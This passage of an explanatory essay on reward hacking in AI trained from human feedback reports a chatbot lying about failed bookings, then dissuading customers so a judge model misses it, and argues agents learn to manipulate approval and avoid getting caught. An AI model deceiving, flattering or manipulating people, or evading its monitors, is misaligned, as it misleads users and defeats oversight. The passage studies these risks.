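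Asking Ruth after she has seen the results would catch some tricks, such as the booking that never existed. But in Byrnes's view, this mostly changes the incentive rather than removing it. Instead of a reason to flatter people for immediate approval, the AI has a reason to brainwash them so that they approve in the end. Having the caregiver leave doesn't solve the problem either, because a learner can game a poor internal copy of the caregiver's rewards, as the one that walked in loops did.

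Williams and colleagues had another language model act as a second judge, removing harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of wanting a booking, which was much harder for the second judge to detect. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

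Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has suggested that the system assigning the reward should become more capable as the agent does, like a caregiver who grows up with the child. Byrnes grants that equally capable AI assistants might keep an agent from drifting very far. But they would still miss something now and then, so the agent would learn that what matters is avoiding getting caught. The assistants would also need good motives of their own.

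People can sometimes notice problems that measurements miss. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but later called that the wrong decision. Ruth's sister, who visits once a month, might play the testers' role by noticing that Ruth has stopped hearing any bad news. Her opinion would be most useful if it never entered the robot's reward, because then the robot would gain nothing by charming her.
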